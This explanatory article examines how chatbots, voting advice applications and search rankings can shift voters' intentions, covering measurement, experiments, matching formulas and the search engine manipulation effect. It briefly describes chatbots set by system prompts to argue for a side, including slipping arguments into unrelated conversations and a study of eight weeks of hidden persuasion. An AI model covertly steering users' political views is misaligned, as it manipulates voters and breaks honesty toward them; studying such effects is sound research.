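# How conversational AI could change the way citizens form voting intentions

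## Voting intentions and how they are measured

Voters have begun to ask conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini political questions in ordinary language, such as what a party plans to do about housing, how two candidates differ, what a ballot measure would change, and sometimes simply whom to vote for. Political scientists and psychologists study whether these conversations alter voting intentions. A voting intention is what a person says, before an election, about whether and for whom they will vote. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to imagine that the election is today. The polling firm Verian did this in the Netherlands in October 2025, the month of a parliamentary election, and its *Zetelpeiling* (2025) put the share of floating voters at 35%, down 15 points from September. Voting intentions can change, and they can differ from actual votes because people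 change their minds, stay at home, or give a pollster an answer they never act on.

Conversational AI assistants, or chatbots, run on large language models. These programs produce replies by predicting what text comes next, using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. After this initial training, developers use further training, called post-training, to shape how the model behaves, for example to make it more helpful or more persuasive. The chatbot's operator can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Post-training and system prompts can each change how a chatbot handles politics without changing how its interface looks to the voter.

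### How people arrive at a vote

Many voters start from a party they usually support. Researchers at the University of Michigan, who began with the American presidential election of 1952, described this as a psychological attachment that people acquire largely from family and surroundings and seldom drop. It still explains much of how Americans vote. In *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) matched a survey panel to turnout records and compared what the same people did in 2020 and 2024. Of Donald Trump's 2020 voters, 85% chose him again, 11% did not vote and 4% chose someone else. Of Joe Biden's, 79% voted for Kamala Harris, 15% did not vote and 6% chose Trump or another candidate. In both groups, more than twice as many people stayed home as switched. A chatbot that only made supporters more eager to vote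 could therefore matter as much as one that converted opponents.

In countries with many parties, voters are often loyal to a group of similar parties. *Veelstemmig*, the public report of the Dutch national election study (Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek), found that about three quarters of voters in 2025 stayed within the bloc they had chosen in 2023 (centre-left, centre-right or radical right), but many moved between parties within each bloc. On average, voters seriously considered just over three parties. Choosing among three similar parties is a much smaller decision than switching blocs, and a small piece of information can settle it.

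Voters also weigh how closely a party's positions on issues agree with their own, which political scientists call congruence, and whether a candidate seems competent, honest or likeable. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) has probably the best evidence on which of these a campaign can shift. It pools surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, in which interviewers asked people before the election how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted, so nobody had to remember when they had decided. Sixty days before the election, 71% of respondents named the choice they later reported. That share had risen by 17 percentage points by the last day, when 12% still did not know, would not say, or named something other than their eventual choice. Between 17% and 29% of voters, depending on whether that last group is included, made up their minds in the final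 two months.

Over the same weeks, people's policy preferences hardly changed, but their views on which issue was most important did, as did their beliefs about the candidates' qualities and positions. Someone who wants lower taxes and more spending on hospitals in August still wants both in October, but may by then care more about hospitals. A chatbot could therefore change someone's vote without changing their opinions on policy, perhaps by giving them a new fact about a candidate or by discussing one issue at length and leaving out another.

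Few people study policy closely, and the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that they have good reason not to. As Atkinson and Saproza (2026) restate his argument in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, learning about policy takes time and effort, and a single vote almost never changes the result, so an individual has no selfish reason to do it. Economists call this rational ignorance. Voters rely instead on shortcuts such as the party label, a newspaper's endorsement, or the opinion of a friend who follows politics. Learning from a chatbot takes less time and effort, which should help, but the chatbot can also become another shortcut if voters adopt its answer as they would a friend's opinion.

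Undecided and weakly attached voters are the most open to changing their voting intentions, because they have fewer fixed views to weigh against a new consideration and many are already close to the line between two choices. The evidence mostly supports this. Le Pennec and Pons found that younger and less educated voters decided faster during the campaign than others, which they interpret as a sign that people who know less beforehand learn more from it. Willocq (2019), reviewing the research on when voters decide, reports that people attached to a party decide sooner and that several studies find more late deciders among women and the young. In the 2025 Dutch election, 40% of voters chose their party in the last few days or on the day itself. The Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek's summary, *Kernbevindingen rapport 'Veelstemmig'* (2026), attributes the first place of the liberal party D66 partly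 to its outsized share of late deciders.

Late deciders are not necessarily easy to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pooled 40 field experiments from the United States, added nine new ones, and found that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in general elections is zero. Le Pennec and Pons found no effect of televised debates either: an average debate accounted for at most 3% of the settling of votes in the last two months. Their explanation is that a steady stream of news, campaign material and talk with friends shapes vote choices, while single events have little effect. American intentions shifted least of all the countries in their data, so results from the United States may understate what happens elsewhere. The effect of chatbots on voting intentions may depend heavily on whether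 talking to one is more like receiving a leaflet or more like a long series of talks with a well-read friend, which is still an open question.

### Where a chatbot can enter

Most simply, a voter can ask a chatbot a question of fact, such as what a ballot measure does or what a candidate has said about pensions. The reply informs the voter's beliefs, and it may be wrong or incomplete. A voter may also ask for a comparison of parties. The reply must then cover some issues and omit others, which could affect the voter's issue priorities, and Le Pennec and Pons saw such priorities change. A voter who asks for a recommendation also leaves the weighing of issues to the chatbot and cannot easily check how it was done. (Voting advice applications, websites that match voters to parties, do a similar job but usually publish their formula.) A chatbot can also argue for a side, openly or by slipping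 the argument into conversations about other things, if someone has written a system prompt telling it to. All of these can occur within one conversation. How many voters use chatbots in these ways is a separate question from how strongly each use affects their voting intentions.

### Points, percentages, odds and standard deviations

Experiments on conversational AI mostly ask people the same questions before and after the conversation. In the American experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) and rated how likely they were to vote on a second scale from 0 to 100. They also said whom they would vote for if the election were that day, with third parties and not voting among the options. *The Levers of Political Persuasion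 with Conversational AI* (2025) used the same kind of scale for policy issues, with three questions per issue, and repeated the questions immediately after the conversation.

Voters' ratings on a preference scale can change without their votes changing. In a hypothetical survey, 100 voters choose between candidates A and B. Each gives a rating from 0 (strongly A) to 100 (strongly B) and votes for B if the rating is above 50. All of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for B, and every rating rises by 4 points. Only voters whose original ratings were above 46 but no higher than 50 switch their votes to B.

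| Voters | Rating before | Rating after | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 firm supporters of A | 5 | 9 | A | A |
| 8 leaning to A | 30 | 34 | A | A |
| 2 barely for A | 48 | 52 | A | **B** |
| 2 barely for B | 55 | 59 | B | B |
| 8 leaning to B | 70 | 74 | B | B |
| 40 firm supporters of B | 95 | 99 | B | B |

Everyone's preference shifted, but only 2 of the 100 votes changed. Candidate B went from 50 votes to 52, a gain of 2 percentage points, which is the unit that matters for an election result. This turned a tie into a 4-point lead. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 points, so an effect of this size could decide a close race if the whole electorate had the conversation.

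How an average shift affects votes depends on who moved. If only the 40 firm supporters of A had moved, by 10 points each, the average would again rise by 4 points, but no vote would change. If only the two voters at 48 had moved, by 4 points each, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a point, but both of their votes would change. A preference scale therefore needs to be paired with a vote question.

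The size of an effect in percentage points depends on what is being compared. In the American experiment, participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than participants who talked to the pro-Trump one. Measured against their own earlier answers, the pro-Harris group moved by 2.1 points. The larger figure is the difference between two chatbots arguing for opposite candidates, while the smaller one is closer to the effect of a single chatbot. A scale also limits how much change it can record near its ends. At least half of the participants already rated their likelihood of voting at 100, the top of the scale. Among Trump supporters who started at 100, that likelihood differed by only 0.8 points between the two chatbot groups, compared with 4.0 points among those who started lower.

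Studies of yes-or-no outcomes such as turnout often report odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the invented survey, the odds of a vote for B rose from 1 (50/50) to about 1.08 (52/48), so the odds ratio is about 1.08. The measure is easy to misread because the same ratio can correspond to different percentage-point changes, depending on the starting point. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only about 93%.

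Standard deviations make it possible to compare studies that use different scales. A standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group, and an effect of 0.1 means that the average moved by a tenth of that spread. The invented voters are sharply divided, with a standard deviation of about 41 points, so their 4-point shift is an effect of roughly 0.1. Real answers on policy tend to vary less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for policies on a scale from 0 to 100 had a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 27. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), reports that a single open argument with a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. If the spread was similar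 in both studies, those effects come to about 10 points and 1 point. Both are changes in attitudes to a policy, so by the reasoning in the table neither translates directly into votes.

### Random assignment and self-selection

To show that a conversation caused a shift, researchers need to know how the same people would have answered without it. They cannot observe that, so they randomly assign participants to chatbots. With enough participants, the groups resemble each other in age, party, interest in politics and even characteristics nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation or from chance. Statistical tests estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. Lin and colleagues compared the groups in their American sample on more than 20 characteristics and found them well matched. They also checked who dropped out, because a chatbot would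 have looked more persuasive than it was if the people it annoyed had quit halfway. In their Canadian experiment, 1,530 of 1,694 participants finished, with no sign that one chatbot drove away more of them than the other.

Comparing people who use a tool with people who do not gives no such protection, because users select themselves. Atkinson and Saproza note that the heaviest users of voting advice applications are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. Suppose that half of citizens are interested in politics and half are not, and that 90% of the interested vote but only 60% of the uninterested. Suppose also that half of the interested use an application, that a tenth of the uninterested do, and that the application has no effect. Turnout will be 85% among users and 71% among everyone else, and a reader could wrongly attribute the 14-point difference to the application.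 Survey researchers can adjust for interest, or any other difference, only if they have measured it. With chatbots the bias could run either way. People who ask one for voting advice may be unusually interested in politics, or they may ask because they are undecided, in which case many of them would have changed their intention anyway.

### Being offered something and using it

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely make people use a voting tool, but they can offer it at random. Suppose they send a link to 10,000 randomly chosen citizens and nothing to another 10,000. In the first group 30% use the tool, and in the second 5% find it by themselves. Turnout is 71% in the first group and 70% in the second, so the offer raised turnout by 1 percentage point. It raised use of the tool by 25 points, so the effect of using the tool, among people who used it because of the link, is 1 divided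 by 0.25, or 4 points. The 4-point estimate holds only if the link affected turnout solely by getting people to use the tool. A message that also reminded people of the election date would break that condition.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The 1 is the relevant figure for a government considering whether to mail out links. The 4 is the tool's effect on people who open it, but only on those who came because of the link, who may differ from those who would have come anyway.

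Le Pennec and Pons describe two debate studies with contrasting results. In one, researchers encouraged a random selection of 505 New York voters to watch the last mayoral debate of 2005. The encouragement increased viewing but did not significantly change their opinions of the candidates. But with so few people, only some of whom watched because of the encouragement, a modest effect would have been almost impossible to detect. In the other, 145 participants saw a presidential debate in a laboratory, where everyone assigned to watch did so, and their immediate ratings of the candidates shifted a lot.

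Most experiments on chatbot persuasion resemble the laboratory study in that the conversation is part of the session. They therefore measure the effect of using a chatbot, usually within minutes, among people who had not sought one out. If such a conversation moved 3 participants in 100, and one voter in ten had one before an election, the result would shift by about 0.3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that these voters respond as the participants did and that the shift lasts until they vote.

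## How voting advice applications match voters to parties, and what they change

Voters could get personalised voting advice long before they could ask a chatbot for it. The first voting advice application appeared in the Netherlands in 1989 as a paper-and-pencil test for secondary-school pupils, and its successors now run online before elections in many democracies. The best known are the Dutch StemWijzer, the Swiss smartvote and the German Wahl-O-Mat, which is run by a federal agency for civic education. Users answer questions on a series of policy issues, and the application compares their answers with the positions of parties or candidates and ranks these by how closely they match. Researchers have studied how this advice affects votes for two decades, so these tools provide the longest record of how people respond to software that matches them with a party.

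### From a questionnaire to a ranked list

The builders first choose the statements. The smartvote team gathered more than 1,500 proposals for the 2019 Swiss elections from party websites, the media and the public, and cut them down to 75 questions (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, 2025). Journalists write the statements for the Danish Kandidattest and look for topics on which candidates disagree, because a statement that all the candidates support cannot separate them. Many builders publish guidelines for this step, but Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave found very little research on whether the statements are methodologically sound (*The content and formulation of statements in VAAs*).

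The choice of statements can favour a party even if every statement is neutral. Using Swiss voters' answers from 2023, Berdoz and colleagues picked the 12 smartvote questions that suited the Greens best in the canton of St. Gallen. With only those questions, the Greens' share of the top recommendations rose by 120%. Asking two questions on nearly the same topic also gives that topic double weight, which helps whichever party is popular on it.

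The builders then need the parties' positions. Smartvote and the Kandidattest send candidates the same questionnaire that voters will see. About 85% of Swiss candidates completed Smartvote's questionnaire for the 2023 election, and they generally could not change their answers after publication. For the British tool WhoGetsMyVote, political scientists place the parties themselves. Candidates know their views best but have a reason to distort their answers, while experts have less reason to distort positions but may misread a vague manifesto.

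Users answer the statements, skip those on which they have no opinion, and can mark some issues as more important. The application turns each answer into a number and applies a matching rule, which in most tools is a version of the same formula:

congruence = −(w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + wₙ × dₙ)

Here d is the distance between the user's answer and the party's on one issue, and w is the weight the user gave that issue. The minus sign means that a larger total distance gives a lower score, so the party with the score closest to zero comes first. Tools differ in how they measure d:

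- A city-block rule takes the plain difference between the two answers.
- A straight-line (Euclidean) rule squares each difference before adding them up. It also takes a square root at the end, which leaves the ranking unchanged.
- An agreement count records 0 if the answers are identical and 1 if they are not, however far apart they are.

| Tool | Answer options | Weights for answered questions | Distance rule |
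|---|---|---|---|
| smartvote | 4, 5 or 7, depending on the question | 0.5, 1 or 2 | Straight-line |
| Wahl-O-Mat | 3 | 1 or 2 | City-block |
| StemWijzer | 3 | 1 or 2 | Agreement count |
| Kandidattest | 4 | 1 or 2 | City-block |
| iSideWith | 2 | 5 levels, values undisclosed | Adjusted agreement count |

Finally, most tools convert the score into a percentage by comparing the total distance with the largest distance possible. A 75% match therefore means that the user and the party are a quarter of the way to complete disagreement, not that the party has a 75% chance of being the right choice. Many smartvote users have a best match below 70%.

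### One voter, three issues, two parties

Suppose a voter rates three statements, on housing, nuclear power and migration, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Party A matches the voter exactly on housing and nuclear power but is far away on migration. Party B differs somewhat from the voter on all three.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
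| Build more social housing | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Build a nuclear power station | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Admit fewer migrant workers | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With the city-block rule and equal weights, A scores −3 and B scores −4, so the voter sees A at the top with a 75% match and B below it with 67%. If the voter marks migration as important and its weight doubles, A falls to −6 and B to −5, and B wins. Changing the distance rule has the same result without any action by the voter:

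| Distance rule | Weights | Party A | Party B | Top match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | All equal | −3 | −4 | A |
| City-block | Migration doubled | −6 | −5 | B |
| Squared differences | All equal | −9 | −6 | B |
| Agreement count | All equal | −1 | −3 | A |

No rule is correct for everyone. Squaring the differences suits a voter who could not support a party with an opposite view on any major issue, while counting matches suits one who wants as many shared positions as possible. The builders choose one rule for all users, few of whom know that there was a choice. Smartvote multiplies each difference by the question's weight before squaring it, so a question with double weight counts four times as much. Its website lists the weights on an information page but does not show them beside the questions.

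Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recalculated matches from real answers given by StemWijzer users and also found that the advice depended strongly on the matching rule. In the Swiss data, the Centre party received 22% of top recommendations under smartvote's straight-line rule and 16% under an agreement count, while the Social Democrats rose from 15% to 19%. The straight-line rule squares differences, which helps parties in the middle because they are rarely very far from anyone. For the same reason, candidates gain by sounding moderate. Berdoz and colleagues calculate that a party's share of recommendations could rise by as much as 248% if all its candidates softened each "yes" to "rather yes". They also found that the straight-line and city-block rules each put a list from the user's preferred party first about 41% of the time, so this measure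 gives little reason to prefer either.

Even the numbers assigned to the answer buttons can change a voter's match. The Kandidattest scores "agree" as equally far from "strongly agree" and from an unseen neutral point, but nobody has measured whether voters see it that way. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) built simulated voters by randomly altering some of the answers of real candidates, then doubled the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" in the scoring. With the same answers, 37.7% of the simulated voters got a different top candidate and 21.9% a different top party. Real voters' answers follow party lines less neatly than candidates' do, so the true shares may be higher or lower.

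### Who uses them

The Dutch tool StemWijzer recorded 6,500 users in its first online edition in 1998 and more than 9 million in 2023, when the Netherlands had about 13 million eligible voters. These counts include repeat uses by the same person. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) instead uses post-election surveys from 48 elections in 15 democracies. In the most recent elections, the share of respondents who had used such a tool ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland, both in 2023. The share had grown in nearly every country and tended to be higher where voters had more parties to choose from. These estimates probably overstate use across democracies in general, because election studies tend to include a question about these tools only where they are already popular.

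Users of voting advice applications tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in politics than voters as a whole. A 60-year-old was about 20 percentage points less likely to use one than a 30-year-old. People with higher education were about 20 points more likely to use one than people with only primary schooling, and people interested in politics were about 15 points more likely than those who were not. Users also lean somewhat to the left. Age and political interest have come to matter less over twenty years, but users still differ from other voters in these ways.

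### What surveys and randomised trials report

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, pooled 55 effects from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in 9 countries. The odds of voting were 1.87 times as high for users as for non-users, so if 70% of non-users vote, about 81% of users do. The odds of changing vote choice were 1.44 times as high, so if 20% of non-users switch parties, about 26% of users do. Users also knew slightly more about party positions, although the evidence for this was weak.

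These would be large effects for a few minutes on a website. By comparison, door-to-door canvassing raises turnout among the people it reaches by about 0.8 percentage points in European studies and 2.5 in American ones. Half of the turnout effects in the meta-analysis came from surveys that asked people once, after the election, whether they had used the tool and whether they had voted. When Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz looked only at the randomised experiments, the odds ratios shrank to 1.24 for turnout and 1.04 for vote choice, and neither differed reliably from 1, the value that indicates no effect.

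The experiments did not settle the matter, however. There were only five estimates for each outcome, and the margin of error for the turnout odds ratio ran from 0.90 to 1.72. If turnout started at 70%, that range would include anything from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise. Results also varied between trials. The largest effect on turnout, an odds ratio of 1.71, came from a study of Italian voters in the 2013 election.

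*Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (Munzert, Barberá and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial from the 2017 German federal election. The researchers encouraged randomly chosen members of a sample of more than 1,000 citizens to complete a voting advice application, then followed the sample with surveys and data on their online activity. They found no effect on turnout or vote choice, but the encouraged group learned more about where parties stood. The odds ratio for a change in vote choice was 1.22, with a margin of error from 0.71 to 2.11, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect.

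### Self-selection or weak experiments?

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz suspect that self-selection inflated the survey results, because people who care about politics use these tools and would have voted anyway. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, agree that this is a problem but argue that the experiments underestimated the effect, for three reasons.

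Many people did not do what the researchers asked. In the German trial, 65% of the encouraged group used a voting advice application, but so did 29% of the others, a gap of only 36 points. In a Swiss trial the figures were 83% and 69%, a gap of 14 points. If using the tool made people 5 points more likely to vote, the German groups would differ in turnout by 1.8 points and the Swiss groups by 0.7. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance in samples of one or two thousand people.

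The researchers also measured vote switching, because they did not know what advice each person had received. If a tool's advice leads one wavering supporter to stay with her party and another to leave his, it has affected two votes, but the overall rate of switching may not change, and the researchers could not have detected the effect.

Finally, the trials captured the tool's effect only on people who used it because of the encouragement, not on voters who seek it out.

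Germann, Mendez and Gemenis (2023), in *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?*, avoided these problems by building an experiment into applications already in public use in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom. They asked users how likely they were ever to vote for each party, putting the question to a random half just before showing the results and to the other half just after. Everyone had chosen to use the tool, so self-selection could not produce a difference between the halves. The researchers also had each user's congruence score for each party, on a scale from −100 to +100.

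In all five countries, and again in a second British election, users became more favourable to parties that the tool showed as close and less favourable to those it showed as distant. A good match raised the stated likelihood of voting for a party by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% to 20% of a standard deviation. In some countries the effect was larger for undecided voters or those with little interest in politics, but neither pattern held everywhere. The analysis covered only users who agreed to answer an extra question, about 20% to 44% of users depending on the country. Its main weakness is that both halves eventually saw the advice, so the experiment measured the effect after a few minutes but not whether it lasted.

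Germann and colleagues then ran a survey experiment that could follow people over time, before the 2024 British general election. They sent a random half of about 3,350 participants to WhoGetsMyVote and required them to enter a code from its results page to finish the survey and be paid, and 99.7% of them completed it. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions without seeing results, so the researchers could work out what advice each of them would have received.

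| Effect of using the tool | Right after | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness to top-ranked party (0–10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share choosing it in this election | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points |

The last figure, 1.6 points, is the effect on the vote that people reported after the election, and it was too small to distinguish from zero. The tool raised the share voting for the top-ranked party by 6.7 points among people who had no clear intention beforehand, but had practically no effect among the decided. British voters often avoid small parties that cannot win locally. When the researchers counted the party that tactical voters said they really preferred, the overall effect rose to 3 points, which suggests that advice could matter more under proportional representation.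 They also repeated the older method, looking only at vote switching, and found no effect, even among the undecided, although the same people's preferences had moved towards the advice.

These participants were paid and were probably more attentive than usual. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 people who used the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, the effect on preferences right after the advice was half as large. Neither experiment found an effect on turnout.

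*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) reports a similar result from the largest encouragement trial so far, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European elections. The encouragement had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge or the rate of vote switching, which was about 18% in both groups. The researchers also used the users' results to compare parties that narrowly came first in a user's ranking with parties that narrowly missed first place. Such parties differ by perhaps one point of agreement, so any jump in votes between them must come mainly from the top place itself. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points.

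For turnout, self-selection better explains the gap between surveys and experiments. Two large recent trials, one with almost perfect compliance, found no effect where surveys had found large ones. For party choice, weak experiments explain much of the gap, since effects appeared once researchers could take the advice into account. But those effects are a few points, are largest among undecided voters, and fade within two weeks.

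### Smartvote across the Swiss cantons

These trials all rely on survey answers. Switzerland offers evidence from official results, because its cantons adopted smartvote for their own elections at different times. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared changes in cantons that introduced it with changes over the same years in cantons that had not yet done so. This removes the effects of lasting differences between cantons and of national trends, provided the cantons would otherwise have changed in parallel. The data covered 135 elections in 23 cantons from 1995 to 2018.

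In federal election surveys, smartvote users reported turnout 16.9 points higher than non-users. In the cantonal results, the introduction of smartvote raised turnout by 0.06 points, effectively zero. These results could still miss a modest effect, because smartvote gave only enough recommendations to cover 16 to 18% of voters. Even a 5-point rise among its users would have moved a canton's turnout by less than a point, and the estimate has a margin of error of more than a point either way. The results do rule out an effect on users close to 16.9 points.

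Voting behaviour changed slightly after smartvote arrived. In these elections, voters can strike candidates from a party's ballot and add names from other parties. The share of modified ballots rose by 2 percentage points and the share of votes going to candidates from other lists rose by 2.5 points, though both estimates are only borderline significant. One would expect these changes from a tool that ranks individual candidates regardless of party. No party's overall vote share changed reliably, because votes moving in different directions roughly cancelled out.

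### From a changed formula to a changed result

Knudsen and colleagues estimate that spacing the answer options differently could shift 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark. They multiply three shares: the 62% of eligible Danes who reported in surveys that they had used a voting advice application in 2022, the 45% of users who said they followed its advice, and the share of users whose top party changes with the spacing. They call the result a loose upper bound, and it is probably far too high, because people who say they followed the advice may have already intended to vote that way. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz excluded studies that relied only on such statements for this reason.

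The trials allow a more cautious estimate. Out of 100 Danish voters, about 62 would use a tool, and with the wider spacing about 14 of those 62 would see a different party at the top. If 2 to 6% of those 14 changed their vote as a result, as the jump measured by Frese and colleagues suggests, fewer than one voter in 100 would vote differently. That is between half a seat and one and a half seats, before opposite changes cancel out. This assumes that Danish voters in a national election respond like those in the three countries of the European trial. A shift of this size could still decide a very close election, and the changes would not cancel out if a design consistently favoured one party.

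Outsiders can work out such estimates because the builders share enough to repeat the calculation. The agency behind Wahl-O-Mat publishes its formula, and smartvote explains its rule and weights. Politools, which runs smartvote, and the publisher of the Kandidattest both gave researchers the candidates' answers. Berdoz and colleagues used such data to recalculate the recommendations smartvote gave in 2023. They could not fully reproduce those involving a few candidates who had deleted their profiles or 17 whom smartvote had allowed to correct mistakes. They also found that smartvote ranked tied candidates alphabetically by surname, which gave some of them a marked advantage. Politools is now considering a different distance rule.

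A published matching rule can still be unfair, and almost no voter will check it. But it always gives the same ranking for the same answers, so one researcher with the data can find a flaw that affects millions of users. Chatbots have no such formula to inspect. When the rights organisation Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of views that exactly matched those of Hungarian parties, both often failed to pick the right party.

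## How search rankings and single answers move undecided voters

Search engines also give voters a ranked list, but they rank web pages instead of parties, and their operators do not publish the formula. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in PNAS that the order of such a list can shift the preferences of undecided voters. They named this the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, and drew far-reaching conclusions from it. Later experiments from his institute replaced the list with a single answer, either in a box on the screen or from a voice assistant. These experiments are the closest forerunners of research on chatbots.

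### Thirty web pages in three orders

Epstein and Robertson began with three laboratory experiments in San Diego, each with 102 participants. They used the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott, because Americans would know little about either candidate and have no fixed preference. Participants read short biographies, rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that worked much like Google, before answering the same questions again.

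Kadoodle showed everyone the same 30 real search results, six to a page, with links to copies of the web pages. Independent raters had scored how strongly each web page favoured one candidate. One group saw the results ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone could open any of the web pages, so only the order could explain a systematic difference between the groups.

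In the next two experiments the researchers masked the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate onto the first screen of results, in fourth place in the second experiment and third place in the third. They repeated the third-place version online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The last experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters who had not yet cast their ballots. Each ranking favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group.

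### Vote manipulation power

The paper's main measure is vote manipulation power. If x people in the biased groups choose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ do so afterwards, then:

vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x

Suppose 100 undecided voters split 50 to 50 between two candidates and then see rankings that favour candidate A. If 60 now choose A, the manipulation power is 10 divided by 50, or 20%, although A has gained only 10 percentage points. The measure depends heavily on the starting point. If 20 people had chosen A at first and 30 did so afterwards, the same 10-person gain would give a manipulation power of 50%.

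Both figures follow from the counts that Epstein and Robertson published:

| Experiment | People who saw a biased ranking | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | Manipulation power | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, mask in fourth place | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, mask in third place | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
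| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The 63.3% figure comes from a net change of 19 people, and the American online sample gives a much firmer estimate. The Indian participants knew the candidates and were living through the campaign. Their gain was about a fifth of the American gain in percentage points.

Epstein and Robertson also used manipulation power to estimate the largest lead that a biased ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race:

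win margin = share of voters who are online × share of those who are undecided × manipulation power

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and manipulation power is 25%, the margin is 2 percentage points. If manipulation power is 10.6%, the Indian figure, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. The formula assumes that undecided voters would otherwise split evenly, that all undecided voters who are online see the biased ranking, and that they keep their new preference until they vote.

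Epstein and Robertson expected a manipulation power of at least 20% in real elections, partly because their estimate for India rises to 19.8% without the 56 participants who reacted against the favoured candidate. But excluding people who reacted this way will raise any such estimate. To achieve the higher figure, a search engine would have to identify them in advance, which Epstein and Robertson think a company with detailed user profiles could do.

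### Why people follow the order

Search users rarely click past the first page of results. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, which Epstein and Robertson cite, 91.5% of clicks went to the first page and 32.5% to the very first result. Users of Kadoodle, the mock search engine in their experiments, clicked in nearly the same pattern. Many people also trust search engines. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 66% of search users called them a fair and unbiased source of information.

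Epstein attributes this trust to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer usually comes at or near the top, so people learn that higher means better and apply this to questions such as who the best candidate is. In one of his experiments, politically biased rankings had less effect on participants after the researchers put the answers to simple questions at random positions in the results.

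*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), by another research group, suggests that the order of search results affects opinions mainly by determining what people read. Participants saw results in either a strongly biased or a minimally biased order. The bias helped predict how far their opinions moved only when they clicked through to the articles.

Few participants noticed the bias. In San Diego, 25% noticed it when there was no mask, and none did when the mask was in third place. In the American online sample 8.6% noticed, and in India 0.5%. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, to avoid suggesting the answer. Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people from it. Manipulation power in the American sample was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among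 the rest. The difference could be due to chance, and people who noticed may have read more of the pages.

### Alerts and replications

A search engine or browser extension could alert people to bias they cannot see. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested this with 3,600 people, most of them American, using search results about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in the 2015 British election. Without an alert, manipulation power was 39.0%, close to the earlier American figure. A banner naming the candidate favoured by the ranking reduced it to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate that page favoured reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the labels read further down the list, especially from the 16th result, where pages favouring the other candidate began. The alerts showed which way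 the bias ran, unlike a general warning that AI may be biased. Only alternating the two candidates' pages prevented the effect, and the researchers compare this to an equal-time rule.

The effect also appears outside elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, showed search rankings that favoured one view to people without strong beliefs about artificial intelligence, fracking, or whether people are born gay. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the 25.0% rise meant 31 more people out of 246, or about 13 percentage points, although 38% of participants noticed the bias.

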